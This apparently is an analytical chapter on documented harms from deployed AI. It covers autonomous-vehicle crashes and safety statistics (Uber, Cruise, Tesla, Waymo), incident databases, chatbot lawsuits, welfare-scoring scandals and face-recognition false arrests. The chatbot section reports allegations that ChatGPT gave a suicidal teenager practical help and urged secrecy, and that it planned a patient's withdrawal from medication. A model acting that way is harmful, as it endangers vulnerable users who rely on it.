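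The term "self-driving" is used for both driver-assistance systems and driverless cars. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a person watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. A driverless car, such as a Waymo taxi, has nobody at the wheel. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the safety of Tesla's supervised system depends on both the software and the driver's ability to monitor it and intervene. A good record for driver assistance therefore doesn't show that the software could drive safely alone. Companies also test driverless systems with an employee behind the wheel, and one of those tests led to the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

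### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with one operator on board, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software had interpreted her in the last few seconds before the crash.

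| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
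| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg's classification kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

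The car's brakes were good enough to prevent the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on braking. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away.

The software then did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but no alert told her that it had begun. After the delay, the software calculated that its strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the brakes had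 reached the maximum Uber allowed as soon as the software predicted the collision, the car would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and its managers rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators looking away. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and that it had no formal safety plan. Other factors listed by the NTSB were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and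 Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

This crash involved several of the research problems that Amodei and colleagues had described two years earlier. Uber had not designed for a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road at night, so this was a case of distributional shift. The software's classification of her changed repeatedly within a few seconds, which was a useful warning that its output was unreliable. If it had slowed the car in response, it wouldn't have needed to identify her correctly. The operator's inattention is a problem of human oversight. The NTSB calls it automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works.

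Uber's repairs, however, needed little new science. It changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, and it put a second operator back in the car. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so the result is weak evidence about how the car would handle other situations its designers had not expected.

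### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In a recall notice the next month, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision, so the car had tried to move out of traffic.

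Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump but dangerous when someone may be trapped under the car. The software misunderstood the situation and applied an ordinary safety routine. The car should have stayed where it was, though in other cases stopping can be the dangerous choice, as it is for Amodei and colleagues' box-carrying robot. No fixed fallback is safe in every situation, so a system needs some way to recognise which situation it is in, or to ask a person before it moves again.

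Cruise was dishonest afterwards, and better software would not have fixed that. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless service and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites an article in The Drive headlined "California Says Cruise Lied About Robotaxi Crash Footage, Suspends Operations". In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

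Cruise's crash rate had already looked poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise's had 58.6 under one permit and 63.9 under another. These rates come from only about 44 Cruise crashes and 14 Waymo crashes, most of which may not have injured anyone. But a fourfold difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is a good reason to judge each company's safety separately.

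### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA spent almost three years investigating Autopilot and closed the main investigation in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot let drivers do too much while paying too little attention. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether those warnings worked. More recently, the agency began investigating Tesla's more advanced self-driving software because of 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

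The best-known lawsuit concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

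In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

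Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the verdict, which it says would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The verdict concerns legal responsibility for one crash, so it cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall.

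The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund, reported in July 2024 that crash records and insurance data offered little evidence that driver assistance systems prevent collisions. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years. IIHS's president called the technology a convenience feature, "like power windows or heated seats".

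Tesla's own figures show about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised self-driving system engaged, compared with about 0.7 million for the US average. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* objects that the average includes drunk drivers and other bad drivers, and that companies seldom compare their cars with similar vehicles and drivers. Tesla's figure is also higher because alert drivers prevented some crashes by taking over.

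McGee's crash resembles the Tempe crash more than the Cruise accident, even though Autopilot was a product on sale and Uber's car was a prototype. Tesla and Uber both relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and both times that person was distracted by a phone. Better software may make this worse, since drivers have less reason to watch a system that rarely fails. Researchers can study how to keep people alert, how to warn them in time, and when a car should slow down because its driver has stopped looking at the road. A company can also remove the human supervisor, but then the software has to be good enough to drive without one.

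### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest published record of driverless operation in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

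The crash numbers in the table are calculated from Waymo's published totals and percentages. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's crash count, not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
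| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Chance does not explain differences this large. A poorly chosen benchmark could still mislead, so how Waymo built its benchmark matters more than the confidence intervals. Waymo started with police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. The comparison counts every Waymo vehicle in a crash, whoever was at fault.

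People fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even very minor ones. For injury crashes, Waymo therefore raised the human rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. That percentage is a national estimate and could be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

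Another easy mistake is to compare Waymo's figures, which count its own crashed vehicles, with the national number of crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The comparison therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians instead of 93, 9 involving cyclists instead of 65, and 2 involving no other vehicle or road user instead of 72. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

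In most rear-end crashes involving a driverless car, the driverless car is in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from all operators and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. If driverless cars caused some of these crashes by braking abruptly, the ratio would make them look safer than they are. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind, though that doesn't rule out harsh braking just beforehand.

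### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo employees helped develop the method behind these figures and published it in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo calculates the newer totals itself, using the same method. An independent study is therefore valuable, and IIHS published one in July 2026.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those in state police records, counting only crashes that a human driver would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, over nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

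The overall result varied a lot by city. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was relatively small.

Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for much of their data. Companies file the federal crash reports themselves, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors without their mileage. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports because they were duplicates, described events off public roads or did not describe real crashes.

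Jang's analysis shows two problems with this data. Towing is a misleading sign of a severe crash, because operators often tow a driverless car that has hardly any damage but can't continue by itself. Only the operator's vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. The companies' written accounts are also incomplete. Jang used a language model to decide which accounts described a crash serious enough to report to the police. The model rejected 46 per cent of the crashes in which a separate field of the form named a police agency, because the written account never mentioned the police.

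Insurance claims offer a partial check because they come from people seeking money from Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars can't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

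In Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a journalist also reviewed each of 45 of the company's most serious crashes and attributed most of them to human error. Perhaps the clearest case of Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off and a passenger suffered a minor injury.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the comparison, because a Waymo taxi often has nobody inside and a crash then has fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car, and that this accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. In this comparison, injuries occurred in 28 per cent of all driverless crashes, 44 per cent of driverless crashes with someone on board, and 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. If Waymo's 183 injury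 crashes rose in the same proportion as the increase from 28 to 44 per cent, there would be about 285, still 72 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Empty cars also raise doubts about Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury. Waymo's estimate is based on human drivers otherwise covering all 271 million miles, but a taxi driving to its next customer covers miles that a private car would not. If half of Waymo's miles were driven empty, for example, an 82 per cent reduction per mile would be a 64 per cent reduction per mile of useful travel. That would still be a large benefit, but fewer than 841 people would have been spared. Taxis with human drivers also drive empty, so the right adjustment depends on how Waymo's customers would otherwise have travelled.

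Waymo also chose where to drive. Its comparison includes no driving in snow or on freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped. The record is therefore good evidence about city streets in mild weather, but much weaker evidence about snowy country roads.

### How many miles would prove it

Waymo does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, explains why this is hard to show. It uses the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

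If a fleet has the human death rate r, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, while a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74 per cent chance. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

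Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, which is close to the threshold, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was hardly to blame, but if a fleet's record excludes deaths that others caused, the human benchmark must exclude such deaths too.

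The benchmark also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US death rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At its 2022 figure of 1.34, the fleet would need about 224 million miles without a death. The national average also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right standard for a taxi on city streets.

Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is much easier than measuring how good it is. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before that many people died, and a safer fleet would have to drive further. No company could reasonably collect that evidence before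 putting its cars on the road.

Researchers therefore use more common outcomes. Waymo's benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, about 19 times the national death rate, so the same calculation requires only about 14 million miles without such a crash. But a system might prevent many injuries and still cause a rare disaster. Waymo has tried to address this by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they reconstruct crashes that human drivers had, they can't include the ones that only a machine would have.

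The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same. Waymo updates its software often and combines the miles driven by every version, so an update can introduce a new fault without much effect on the combined record.

### School buses, floods and freeways

One such fault put children at risk. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

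Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation to NHTSA that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore drive on if it calculated that it might be in the way. The fault was a conflict between two objectives rather than a failure to detect the bus, and it resembles the example of a cleaning robot that follows its instructions in a way no one wanted. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, when Waymo already had around 100 million miles of mostly reassuring data.

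Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 17 November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The recall was a formality because Waymo owns the cars and had already updated them. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that month that the cars were now better than human drivers "in this important area". But according to BGR, the Austin school district had already recorded at least five more violations after an update that was supposed to fix the problem.

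On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was investigating whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry is unfinished, so nobody outside the company can yet say whether the repair failed or the later violations had another cause.

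Other problems in 2026 also involved unusual conditions. In April an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The software had detected the water but responded incorrectly, so better sensors alone would not have helped. In June the company recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents of cars driving onto sections of freeway closed for construction, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*.

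In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more of its cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then issued two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem it had not yet finished fixing. The other followed a collision at an intersection, where a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents.

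NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a crash in Santa Monica in January, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. That may well be true, but the company based the claim on its own analysis. Investigators may ask whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

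Most of these failures hardly affect Waymo's crash statistics. Illegally passing a school bus doesn't count unless somebody gets hurt, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A fleet can therefore have an excellent injury record and still be dangerous in particular situations. A fault in Waymo's software also affects thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding of the school bus rule affects only one. Repairs can also reach the whole fleet quickly, as when Waymo restricted driving in bad weather for all its cars on the same day as the flood.

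### What research can achieve and what delay could cost

These failures support the present-harm argument whether or not the existential-risk claim is true. Herzberg and Benavides died in crashes involving systems far less capable than those in Carlsmith's argument. Whether methods that make cars safer would also work on much more advanced AI is a separate question.

The good record supports the argument too, because it shows that software can become much safer than the average driver, though that outcome was not inevitable. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available driverless system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It demonstrated 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times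 as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations, which is a practical reason to do such research before a company puts its cars on the road.

The crash data cannot show how much of Waymo's success came from safety research. The company uses expensive sensors and detailed maps, restricts where its cars go, and has staff who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Replacing human drivers also removes the risk of drunk driving, and the cars are designed to keep to the speed limit. Some of the improvement probably comes from careful management of ordinary engineering, which Uber lacked in 2018. People who want fewer deaths from present systems should therefore support enforcement and good management as well as new research.

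If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their adoption means more people will be hurt in crashes. Road crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles, or roughly 200 fewer for every billion miles of human driving that its cars replace. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks analysing an earlier version of the data, saw a strong case for treating the technology as a public-health breakthrough. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

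The RAND result applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and a company can't know whether a new system is safer without testing it. The result would have been a poor reason to put more Cruise cars on the road in 2023. Rushing can also delay deployment. California took Cruise's driverless cars off its streets after the dragging and banned Waymo from its freeways after the construction-zone incidents.

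## Recorded harm from other AI systems in use

Researchers can calculate crash rates for Waymo's cars, but most other AI systems have no comparable record. Nobody has to file a report when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a welfare office's software wrongly flags a family. Evidence of such harm comes mainly from collections of news reports, court cases and official inquiries, which are much more useful for learning how something went wrong than how often it happens.

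### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report. Each incident gets a number, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which software compiles from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events that involve AI. An event is an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. On 15 September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

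Courts and official inquiries examine far fewer cases in much more detail. An inquiry can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. Lawsuits start with one side's account, and many settle before a judge or jury tests it.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often someone records the harm, but the databases give only the combined result. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Assuming people recorded a constant share of the harm, a yearly doubling in AI use would mean that harm per use fell by a quarter each year, while 20 per cent yearly growth in use would mean that it rose by a quarter each year.

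The share of incidents that people record also changes. The database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of more than a third. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says he had searched back through local news from Kosovo for cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency. Totals for past years also keep changing as people add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

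The OECD's total is unstable for other reasons. The figure on its monitor fell from 17,629 to about 17,048 in three days, with no stated reason. The OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024, and it acknowledges that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to be counted as a separate event.

The monitor also counts warnings. It lists two separate hazards for 12 September 2026 that are plainly the same event, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman's call to slow down AI development. An entry for the next day covers Jacob Coxon's warnings. The total is a poor measure of present harm because it mixes harm that people have suffered with statements about existential risk.

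### A teenager's death and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, describes the complaint his parents filed that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him practical help, and that when he wrote about leaving a sign so that someone would stop him, it urged him to hide the sign. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, while the conversations continued.

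OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Raine broke its terms of use, had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his requests for help. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes the conversations selectively. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check this claim.

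The public record contains no finding yet on who is right. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California courts have coordinated many of the private suits against OpenAI in a single proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion, repeating the allegations about Raine, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

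In the best-known similar case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The case ended without any finding on whether the chatbot caused his death.

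If the Raines' account is accurate, both the model and its deployment failed. The model encouraged secrecy when it should have encouraged their son to get help. The software had flagged hundreds of messages, so detecting the danger was apparently not the main problem. OpenAI could have made the chatbot stop and refer him to a crisis line without new research.

False alarms make stronger responses harder. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* cites OpenAI's figure that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, it would raise 300,000 false alarms a week. OpenAI could show all those people a helpline number at almost no cost, but it couldn't have staff contact 300,000 families. Research that reduced false alarms would make it more practical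 to involve a person.

In the same article, the parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user wants, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. OpenAI could presumably have made the medical rule just as strict, but getting a model to follow a rule through months of conversation is a technical problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

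The problem persists in a version of ChatGPT made for teenagers. Oregon's complaint cites tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that used more than 200 prompts calling for a crisis response. ChatGPT offered no source of help in 25 per cent of cases. This finding is more useful to researchers than another lawsuit because they can repeat the tests after each change to the model.

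### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of claiming too much childcare benefit. Many had to repay large sums, and some lost their homes or jobs. From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. The system used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory.

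Most of the financial damage came from the decisions officials made next. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid the last few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, a decision that required no risk model.

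A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. Parents recognised as victims can claim at least €30,000, and the compensation programme has taken years.

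Fairness research could have helped the tax authority detect the discrimination. If the authority had chosen the same number of families at random, the burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch nationality, but roughly as many families would have faced ruinous demands. A proportionate repayment rule, and courts willing to enforce it, would have prevented much more of the harm than a better model.

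### Robodebt and the definition of an AI harm

Australia had a similar scandal with much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, its government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The scheme would average the annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat the person as having failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits, and demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

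The government raised about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against more than 400,000 people. It conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The government had already refunded the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Whether Robodebt belongs in a record of AI harm depends on the definition of AI. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income using a division that people had programmed, so on the most natural reading it did not infer how to generate its output and was not AI. A looser reading would also count an ordinary payroll program as AI. The Dutch model does qualify, since it learned from examples which applications to treat as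 risky.

Robodebt is relevant to protecting benefit claimants from automated decisions, because a false debt does the same damage whether a learned model or simple arithmetic produces it. A rule that applied only to AI would protect the Dutch parents but not the Australians. Robodebt is not evidence of what AI research could prevent, however, because avoiding its error required no advance in machine learning, only recognizing that some people's earnings vary from month to month.

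The choice also affects any argument based on the size of the harm. Advocates of AI safety research who count Robodebt's victims as evidence of present harm should also admit that their research would not have helped those victims.

### An arrest after a face-recognition match

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, where she says she had never been. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that police had identified her with software from Clearview AI, which searches a huge collection of photographs for similar faces. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 December. By then she had spent more than five months in jail and lost her home and her car.

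Lipps sued the city of Fargo and a detective in September 2026, and the case is pending. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* notes that the city and its police had acknowledged errors in the investigation that March. However, the police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

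Mistakes like this one are unavoidable in searches of this size. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search of 30 million photographs would produce about 30 false matches, and software ten times as accurate would still produce about three. Every match is false if the thief's photograph is not in the collection.

According to Lipps's complaint, police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo police allegedly presented it as a positive identification, although her financial records placed her in Tennessee and she had a neck tattoo that the woman in the surveillance footage lacked. If this is right, ordinary police work would have prevented the arrest. Better software might also have spared Lipps, but the next false match would still have put someone else at risk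 if police handled it the same way.

Police can trust a facial recognition match even when they have evidence against it. In Reno, police arrested a man after a casino's system matched him to someone it had banned, although he was carrying identification in a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. Researchers could help by designing systems that show how uncertain a match is and how many other people look equally similar.

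The law may already be adequate. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The detective's department in that case already had a policy against relying on a match alone, so the main problem was probably enforcement.

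Researchers know of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. The true number could be much higher. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Fox News that police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes, so a suspect may never learn of it. Even with a complete list of wrongful arrests, calculating an error rate would require the total number of searches.

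### Sexual images of real people

In September 2026 New York authorities shut down 12 websites that carried AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 real people, including celebrities and politicians, according to a summary in the OECD's monitor. Atherton lists reports that school pupils in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois made or shared such images of their classmates.

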